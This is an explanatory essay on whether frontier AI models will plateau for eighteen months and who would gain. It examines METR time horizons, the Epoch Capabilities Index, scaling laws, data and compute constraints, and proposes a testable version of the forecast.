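# Will foundation models stop improving for a while, and who would gain if they did?

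## What an eighteen-month plateau would be and how it could be measured

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many products. A few model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones, called frontier models. Many more companies, called application builders, sell software for a particular job or industry, such as contract review or customer service, and pay to use a developer's model in it. Each new model can improve an application builder's product or make it unnecessary.

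Some forecasters and investors expect foundation models to barely improve for about eighteen months, and application builders to gain as a result. The eighteen-month figure has no traceable source. The nearest match is *Part 1* of a newsletter series by TMLS Insights, which describes frontier capabilities as "showing signs of plateauing, arguably for about 12-18 months", but this refers to a period already past. Nobody has said when the forecast's eighteen months begin, which models it covers, or how much they can improve and still count as having plateaued.

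### The parts of a product

Suppose the product reviews contracts for a law firm. It is built on a base model, which is produced by pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, when a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. A base model has learned a lot about language and law, but it continues text rather than doing what a user asks. Post-training makes it better at chosen tasks. The kind of post-training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring approaches more likely. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune the result, which means training it further on data from one field, in this case contracts.

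Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after it has been trained. With more of it, a model can reason for longer before replying or make several attempts, from which the best is picked. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. The law firm's scaffold might fetch the firm's standard clauses and have the model compare its draft against them.

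Only the base model depends on a new round of pretraining. The other parts can improve without one, and by measurable amounts. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), a single-author company paper, uses published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two inference settings, with identical model parameters. Relative to what its coding score would predict, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science was 7.8 percentage points better at the higher setting than at the lower one. The scaffold can also affect scores. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran five models on the same tasks in two test set-ups. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the older set-up, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

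A forecast that "base models will be static" needs to specify whether it means the base model itself or the finished model that an application calls. Forecasters often use "base model" for both, but a finished model can keep improving for years while its base model stays the same.

### Four claims under one word

"Plateau" covers at least four claims, and any one of them can hold while the other three fail.

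If pretraining stopped yielding much, so that each new base model was barely better than the last, public models could still improve through post-training and inference compute. These methods may already account for much of the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, favours growth in reinforcement learning as the explanation for faster progress in 2024 and 2025, but mentions a rival account by Toby Ord that attributes most of the gains to inference compute. The post forecasts that progress will slow to its older trend, rather than halt, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer multiply it cheaply.

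The best public models might also stop improving while base models continue to improve. A developer could train a stronger model and keep it for internal use, or find it too expensive to offer. Only people outside the company would then see a plateau. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, would still have room to rise, and customers would still want better models.

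Scores can also flatten because models are near the top of a test's scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. After that, scores stay flat even if models keep improving. In Amin's data, someone looking only at SWE-bench, a coding test, would have thought the field had stalled, because the five best coding models scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other. The same models were 9.1 points apart on the science test.

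The remaining claim is that models keep improving, on every layer and on tests with plenty of headroom, but at things customers have no use for. If a model that reviews contracts already catches every odd clause, a successor that is better at mathematics is no more useful for that job. TMLS Insights describes something like this as a narrowing gap between "frontier" and "good enough". Users will not all reach this point at once. Where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, a customer may keep paying for more reliable models long after the average task has become easy.

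The bet on application builders depends mainly on a plateau in the best public models, because those are the models that builders and their competitors can buy. Some builders might also benefit if models kept improving but users no longer needed the gains. Detecting that would require data on prices and buying habits, since capability measures would miss it. The rest of this section is about the best public models.

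### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The time horizon measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model, inside a scaffold, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

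P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, since at t = h the formula gives exactly one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need; the model usually finishes several times faster. Its odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

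The main weakness is in the long tasks, which are the ones that now matter for measuring frontier models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Its reading for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. By February 2026 the set had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant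 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as also getting harder to measure.

Uncertainty in the human times weakens a test for a plateau less than it might seem to. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is because an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor cancels when a later horizon is divided by an earlier one. If stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, the resulting bias would not cancel, and he could not test for it.

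A subtler problem is that the same proportional increase in time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes, so trends that start with GPT-4 include this easier range, which may explain part of the fast growth since 2023. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found that the relationship is close to linear, so the problem matters less when comparing today's models with later ones.

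Nearly all the tasks are technical and self-contained, and can be scored automatically. Some people, including Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubt that the results reflect real work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure comes from Epoch AI, a research group, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models have mostly taken different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. But if one model took tests X and Y and another took Y and Z, their results on Y give some evidence of how hard X is relative to Z. With enough overlap, a statistical fit can place every model and benchmark on the same scale. For the original version, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

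The central formula in Epoch AI's method comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a steep benchmark, and about 35 on the shallower WeirdML. The fit estimates all three quantities together, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives each score a better-founded range of uncertainty.

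Ho and colleagues concede that measuring all capability with one number is a large simplification. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 against 167 on software engineering. The overall score would therefore have misled someone choosing a model for coding tools. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries measuring four separate skills instead of overall capability, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

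The more serious weakness is that the index's points may not be evenly spaced. *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. In both, modelling assumptions set the size of a point, and an IQ rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. The essay argues that benchmark data can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, so cannot settle whether AI is accelerating or "hitting the wall". Ho and colleagues did find that their scores track the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). This gives the scale some support, though the time horizon also has uneven steps.

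This objection mostly doesn't apply to a strict plateau. If no later model ranks above the current leader, the highest score has not risen on any scale that preserves the ranking. A scale needs evenly spaced points only to measure how much progress has slowed.

Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would be left out of the index instead of topping it, so the index works only as long as Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks.

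### Eighteen months in numbers

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(548/d) over eighteen months (about 548 days). METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gives three values for d, depending on where the trend line starts.

| Pace | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A 10-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict plateau | none | 0 | ×1 | 10 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | 2.8 | ×7 | 70 hours |
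| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | 4.2 | ×18 | 180 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 6.2 | about ×70 | about 700 hours |

The gap between the rows makes the forecast testable. On the 131-day trend, a model that now manages a long day's work half the time would, by the end of the period, manage more than a month's work at the same success rate. Even a return to the old pace, which many people would experience as a slowdown, would multiply the horizon by seven.

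METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 11 to 35 times over eighteen months. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, because METR's previous set, fitted over the same years, gave 165 days. In March 2026, after publishing the 131-day figure, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

The index yields a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. Eighteen months at that rate corresponds, by their conversion formula, to a horizon about 21 times as long. On the present scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, report a record of 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 24 points in fifteen months, or about 29 in eighteen at the same pace.

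### A test of the forecast

Nobody has supplied terms for the forecast, so these are proposed ones. The forecast covers the period from 11 November 2026, with the index record at 174, to 11 May 2028. Only models available to outside customers count. The forecast is correct if the best of them scores no more than 5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at the end of that period. Both scores must come from the same fit, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new data come in.

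The threshold is 5 points because close rivals already differ by two or three, so with a smaller margin the result would depend on noise. Five points is also about a sixth of the gain that the recent pace would produce. Using the 2025 estimates for the two models that anchor the scale, it corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, though the conversion is rough because Epoch has since changed its fitting method. A rise of about 14 points would match the sevenfold growth of the older trend and would not count as a pause. Anything between 5 and 14 is a slowdown, which may still matter to an application builder but is not the plateau being forecast.

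METR's time horizon can serve as a check, since it should no more than double during a plateau. METR would have to run the old and the new leader on the same tasks, because changing the tasks moved the trend considerably last time. It should report the 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. METR has found the two trends very similar, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the 80% line climbing more slowly in early 2026. Customers who cannot easily check a model's work also depend on the 80% horizon. If the horizon grows while the index stays flat, the first explanations to check are that the index's benchmarks have reached a ceiling and that the gains are confined to software.

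The date when the record first passes 179 is worth noting as well as the final score. Comparing only the starting and final scores would miss a standstill that lasted seventeen months and ended with one strong release, even though an application builder would have had nearly all of the eighteen months forecast. At the pace since GPT-5, the record would pass 179 around February 2027.

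## The case that progress will stall between model generations

The argument for a stall is that each visible improvement in a base model takes several times the computing power of the last one, while the supply of good training text is not growing as fast. Reinforcement learning has made up for this since about 2024, but multiplying the spending on it is cheap only while it is a small part of the budget. After that, the next large gain has to come from a much bigger training run, in a data centre that someone still has to finance and build. Until that data centre opens, the best public models would improve little.

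Each step in this argument has some support, but only the wait for data centres would produce a temporary pause. The others would permanently slow progress or cap one part of it.

### What ten times the compute buys

Developers judge a pretraining run by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

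Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The losses fitted a simple formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model the team built:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

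Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to trade model size against data. With these exponents, the best split has N growing as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss, meaning everything above E, follows

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found problems with the original fit. Its corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a cut of 34%, which makes little difference here.

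The effect on the total loss is smaller still. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Only 0.25 of that is reducible. A tenfold increase in compute, split optimally between parameters and tokens, would reduce the total to about 1.86.

This return may be better than it looks, because loss is a bad guide to how useful a model is. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. If a model reading a contract is unsure of the figure in a liability cap, its loss barely rises, because the figure is only a few tokens among thousands. Yet the lawyer may care about that figure more than anything else on the page. A small fall in loss could therefore matter more to customers than a large one.

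A small gain in reliability per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the steps in a task. It has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. If the error rate falls by 30%, to 0.7%, it has an even chance of getting through about 99 steps, over 40% more.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more direct estimate. It compares models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the training methods stay nearly the same as compute increases. The time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long without any improvement in methods. Two model families are a weak basis for a general rule, but the result is evidence against treating a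 30% cut in loss as a 30% gain in usefulness.

Some observers thought Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, was disappointing for its scale. It used more than ten times the training compute of the best earlier models, but its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed much smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. In an essay from that time, Epoch AI attributed this to xAI's less efficient methods. It argued that the fair comparison was with xAI's own Grok 2, and that the improvement over that model was very large. Epoch AI acknowledged that this comparison probably overstates the effect of scale, because xAI was also catching up on methods.

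Diminishing returns to pretraining imply slower growth if compute stops multiplying, but they don't imply a pause, because under the formula every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion. They also can't explain why a stall should begin now, since returns were diminishing in the same way from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months. The next tenfold step now costs more, but that matters only if developers can't or won't pay for it.

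### Running short of text

The calculation above assumes that data grows along with the model, with about 3.5 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. If a developer has already used all the good text, D cannot grow and extra compute can only go into a larger model. The term A/N^α continues to shrink, but B/D^β stays the same.

The Chinchilla exponents show how much a lack of new data limits improvement. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, the data term makes up about 55% of the reducible loss. Starting from that point, the table compares a developer who has enough new data to keep pace and a developer who has none.

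| Training compute | Reducible loss left, data keeps pace | Reducible loss left, no new data |
|---|---|---|
| ×10 | 70% | 75% |
| ×100 | 49% | 64% |
| ×1,000 | 35% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 55% |

The first tenfold increase in compute helps almost as much without new data as with it, so developers could be slow to notice a data shortage. By the third tenfold increase, the extra compute barely lowers the loss. Even with unlimited compute, a developer with no new text would end up with a higher loss than one with a hundred times the starting compute and enough text to match.

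The Llama 3.1 models are a small example of this. Meta trained the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, and when Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against compute, the line levelled off at high compute. They suspected that the fixed body of text was the cause. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the amount needed to reach the same loss in a run that balanced model size and data well, a single slope fitted all the models better, with R² rising from 0.906 to 0.949, but some of the levelling remained.

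*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repetition, and projects that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Going from 15 to 300 trillion would be enough for a little over two tenfold increases in compute at the Chinchilla proportions. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as new data, though further passes add less and less.

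An expert panel recently endorsed the general concern. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel to assess the field every five years, and it published its third report on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling produced the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the problems are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models.

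The AI100 takeaway that could be cited for a stall ends with the constraints "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". By Constantin's account, the panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. This forecast is about methods, and the panel commits itself to very little about the pace of progress. Its last takeaway is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

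A shortage of text would put a lasting limit on improvement from pretraining on human writing. It would not cause just an eighteen-month pause, because people won't write another few hundred trillion tokens in that time. Developers could still train on images, video and model-generated text, and reinforcement learning produces its own data from the model's attempts. The main uncertainty about the data limit is probably how good these substitutes are. The Chinchilla formula can't resolve that uncertainty, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to ordinary text.

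### The gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning arrived at a convenient time for developers, when the next step in pretraining was becoming expensive. It also started from almost nothing, which affects how long the fast gains can last.

If a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by 9%, from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, nearly doubling the budget. A third raises it to 1,100, five and a half times the previous total. The first two increases fit within an existing budget, or close to it, but the third requires a new generation of data centres.

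Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. Suppose each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about the same amount of capability. If a developer had been increasing that compute tenfold every year, but can now only triple it because its total budget triples each year, the yearly gains from reinforcement learning fall to a little under half their earlier size. The numbers are invented, but under the same assumption, gains slow whenever the total budget grows more slowly than reinforcement learning compute did at first.

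Epoch AI's essay shows that spending on reinforcement learning started from a low level. In early 2025, Epoch expected the coming generation of models to use over ten times GPT-4's training compute overall, but perhaps a hundred times as much for reinforcement learning on reasoning. It also wrote that xAI still had to work out how to spend tens of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, at a time when a large training run could cost several hundred million. Another obstacle, according to the essay, is that reinforcement learning is more serial than pretraining, because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. Buying more chips therefore speeds it up less.

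There are further reasons to expect that the early gains were the easy ones. A base model has already learned a lot of mathematics and programming from its training text, and some of the first improvement probably came from getting it to use that knowledge. Mathematics and code are also easy to check automatically, while a contract review may need a lawyer to judge it. Feedback also takes more compute as tasks get longer, because a model that works for hours may receive only one score at the end, after using far more compute than a short algebra problem needs. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the developer has to run about a hundred of these long attempts for each success.

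Outsiders can't tell when the slowdown will come, because developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute, which would show how much of the cheap expansion is left. Even if the slowdown comes as soon as *METR Time Horizons* forecasts, a return to the older trend would still multiply the time horizon by seven over eighteen months.

This mechanism implies slower growth after a one-off gain. It implies a pause only if the total training budget also stops growing and no other method appears in the meantime. A new kind of training that started at 1% of the budget would be as cheap to scale up at first as reinforcement learning was.

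### Waiting for the next data centre

The timing of compute could explain a temporary pause. Companies add computing power in large steps, and a developer trains on whatever cluster it has until a much larger one is ready.

The best example of a stall between generations is the period after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used ten times the compute of any earlier model. For about two years nobody made another jump of that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, probably used around twice GPT-4's compute, and Grok 3 was the first model to use far more. Many observers at the time felt that progress was slower than they had expected, and some took the slow growth in compute as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

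Epoch AI thought this evidence weak, because there had also been a lull in spending after GPT-3 and there were ordinary reasons for one. The most important is that training gets cheaper if a developer waits. If better methods double the efficiency of training every five months, which is at the high end of Epoch's estimates, a run that costs $300 million today would cost about $75 million in ten months. A developer may do better to use its compute for experiments, serving customers or making smaller versions of its current model until a new run could bring a large enough improvement to justify it.

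Engineering and finance add to the delay. Each tenfold scale-up needs new work on hardware and software, and failed runs are fairly common. The chips also cost far more than the run itself, because they last for years while a training run takes months. A run that uses $300 million of computing time requires a cluster costing $3 billion or more. Companies without their own data centres had to negotiate with cloud providers, who might want to see results from the current models before paying for the next cluster. Even xAI, which built unusually fast, took four months to bring 100,000 chips online.

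Many of the delays in this account affect all developers together, which supports the argument for a stall. If only one company is late, the public frontier still advances because its rivals' models continue to improve, but a general shortage of chips or electricity could delay the whole frontier. Lead times may also be getting longer. Whitfill and colleagues cite an essay, also published by Epoch AI, in which Edelman and Ho (2025) expect growth in compute to slow for this reason.

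However, models can keep improving even when training runs stop growing. Epoch AI describes the gains in capability and cost during the two quiet years as impressive, and credits them to better methods and better data. It calculates that, with efficiency doubling every five months, a tenfold scale-up has the same effect as about 17 months of improvement in methods. This is close to the forecast's eighteen months, but it measures how much progress a jump adds, not whether progress stops before the jump. Over an eighteen-month wait, methods improving at that rate would alone equal a twelvefold increase in compute.

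If compute arrives in large, infrequent steps, progress should slow temporarily and then speed up. Progress would plateau only if methods also stopped improving between those steps.

### If compute for research slows too

Researchers might well stop finding new methods, because they need compute to find them. They test ideas by training models, usually much smaller than the ones their company sells, so a shortage of chips limits these experiments as well as the big training runs. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on this link between compute and new methods.

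Their model has two parts. The time horizon, H, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, M:

H = F(M × C)

Efficiency improves with the compute spent on experiments, X:

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−φ) X^λ

Here λ sets how strongly research responds to compute, and φ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (The letters differ from the paper's, some of which already have a meaning in the Chinchilla formula.) Dividing both sides by M gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to X^λ/M^φ. That rate can hold steady only if M^φ grows as fast as X^λ. In the long run, then, efficiency grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Writing g for a growth rate and γ for the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute,

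g_H = γ (g_C + (λ/φ) g_X)

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of the total, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of all research and development compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the horizon's. The 0.454 from Llama and Qwen is an estimate of γ. The fairly straight lines in that comparison were the paper's check on the theory, though the paper does not present the check as decisive.

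The most important assumption is that progress in methods is limited by compute, not by the number or quality of researchers. This rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

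Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Compared with the simple trend, the forecast delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slower compute growth.

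The delays are longer if returns to compute are declining, as the levelling-off in the Llama data may indicate. In a version of the model that allows for this, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

These are long delays, but the dates don't fit the forecast of a pause. OpenAI's projected slowdown starts in about 2028, and the test proposed above ends in May of that year. In the model, progress also slows rather than pauses, and it stays slower for as long as compute grows more slowly.

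The equation also applies to a wait between data centres. Suppose the largest training runs stop growing for eighteen months while experimental compute grows as before. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI, and at that value the horizon's growth rate falls by roughly half. On METR's trend since 2023, the horizon would become about four times as long over the period instead of 18 times. On the older trend, it would become 2.6 times as long instead of seven. Both of these slower increases exceed the doubling that a plateau allows.

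The horizon would be held to one doubling on the trend since 2023 only if the growth rate of all research compute, including experiments, fell to about a quarter of what it was. That would probably take a financing crisis or a severe shortage of chips or power across the industry, starting soon enough for the effects to show before May 2028. One or two delayed building projects would not slow growth that much.

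Later data have also weakened the model's assumption that the time horizon has grown at a constant rate, doubling every seven months. METR's newer doubling times, for the trends since 2023 and 2024, are much shorter. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, something else was pushing the horizon up. Those who expect a stall can answer that this was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, and that the old relationship between compute and the time horizon will return when that gain is used up. That may be right, but the result would be a return to the seven-month trend rather than a stall, unless compute growth also slowed.

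### The OECD's stall scenario

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set out four scenarios for AI in 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, capabilities level off and the systems of 2030 are not much better than those available when the scenarios were published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about thirty governments, uses the same scenarios and treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, which could happen, for example, because of bottlenecks in data or energy.

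The OECD scenario shows that experts take a stall seriously, but it is not a prediction. It also describes a much longer stall than the eighteen-month pause some investors expect. A stall until 2030 would require causes that last for years, such as a shortage of usable data or electricity. An eighteen-month pause would require a temporary cause, most plausibly a wait for data centres. If data centres were only a year late, the OECD scenario would be wrong, while a true limit on data would give application builders much longer than eighteen months.

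## The case that progress will continue without a long pause

People who expect progress to continue can accept that pretraining yields less than it used to, because a model's abilities also come from post-training, inference compute, better algorithms and better scaffolds. The best public models would stop improving only if all five sources stopped yielding much at about the same time and nobody found another.

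AI progress could continue even if some particular curve flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI with the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft got faster until they neared their limit, and then turbojets took over. The record kept rising through three or four technologies, although progress in each of them flattened. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. If AI is similar, progress will continue as long as developers have another method to try and someone willing to fund it.

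### When one source slows

AI has already been through one such handover. In 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later scores best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

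Someone who tracked only the older kind of model would have missed this. Epoch could not separate the causes because developers increased inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. In that test a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. An application builder in law or customer service may therefore have gained less from the handover than the index implies.

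Scaffolds can improve a model's performance even when the model itself stays the same. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to GLM-5.1. Its success rate on 100 coding tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

Growth in training compute or better methods could each be enough to prevent a plateau. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is elevenfold over eighteen months. By the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found between compute and the time horizon, elevenfold growth would triple the horizon even if methods did not improve, provided that developers had enough good data. If training runs instead stopped growing while research on methods continued, the horizon would become 2.6 to 4 times as long, as calculated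 in the previous section. Both estimates exceed the doubling that a plateau allows.

The weak point is that the sources of progress are not independent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, argues that algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. It also cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a lot of compute. A serious chip shortage would therefore slow several sources at once, so having five of them would help less than it seems to.

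The same dependence makes a shortage of text less worrying, because reinforcement learning in effect uses compute to make data. *AI in 2030* gives this as a reason to think training can keep growing even if developers run out of human writing. Much of the case for continued progress therefore depends on the supply of compute.

### The supply of computing power

That supply is still growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the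 quarter that ended in July.

These figures are for new chips, which add to those already installed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the installed total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The distinction matters for a pause because the installed total keeps rising even if sales stop growing.

If quarterly chip sales froze at their present level for eighteen months, the number of installed chips would still grow to about 2.2 times its current size, ignoring chips that owners retire. Sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, so the chips now installed amount to just under five quarters of sales at the present rate, and the eighteen months would add six more. Growth over that period would average a little under half the rate since 2022. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of research compute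 has to fall to about a quarter of its earlier rate before the time horizon is limited to one doubling. If research kept its share of the chips, a freeze in sales would not slow the growth of research compute that much.

The capacity to run AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents better than their raw speed suggests. Epoch expects the growth to slow. The extra capacity also helps reinforcement learning, which depends on running the model many times.

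However, research may not keep its share of the chips. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers and training the next model, and customers bring in money sooner. This competition for chips could be the main technical threat to continued progress, since it could limit research even while the world's total compute grows.

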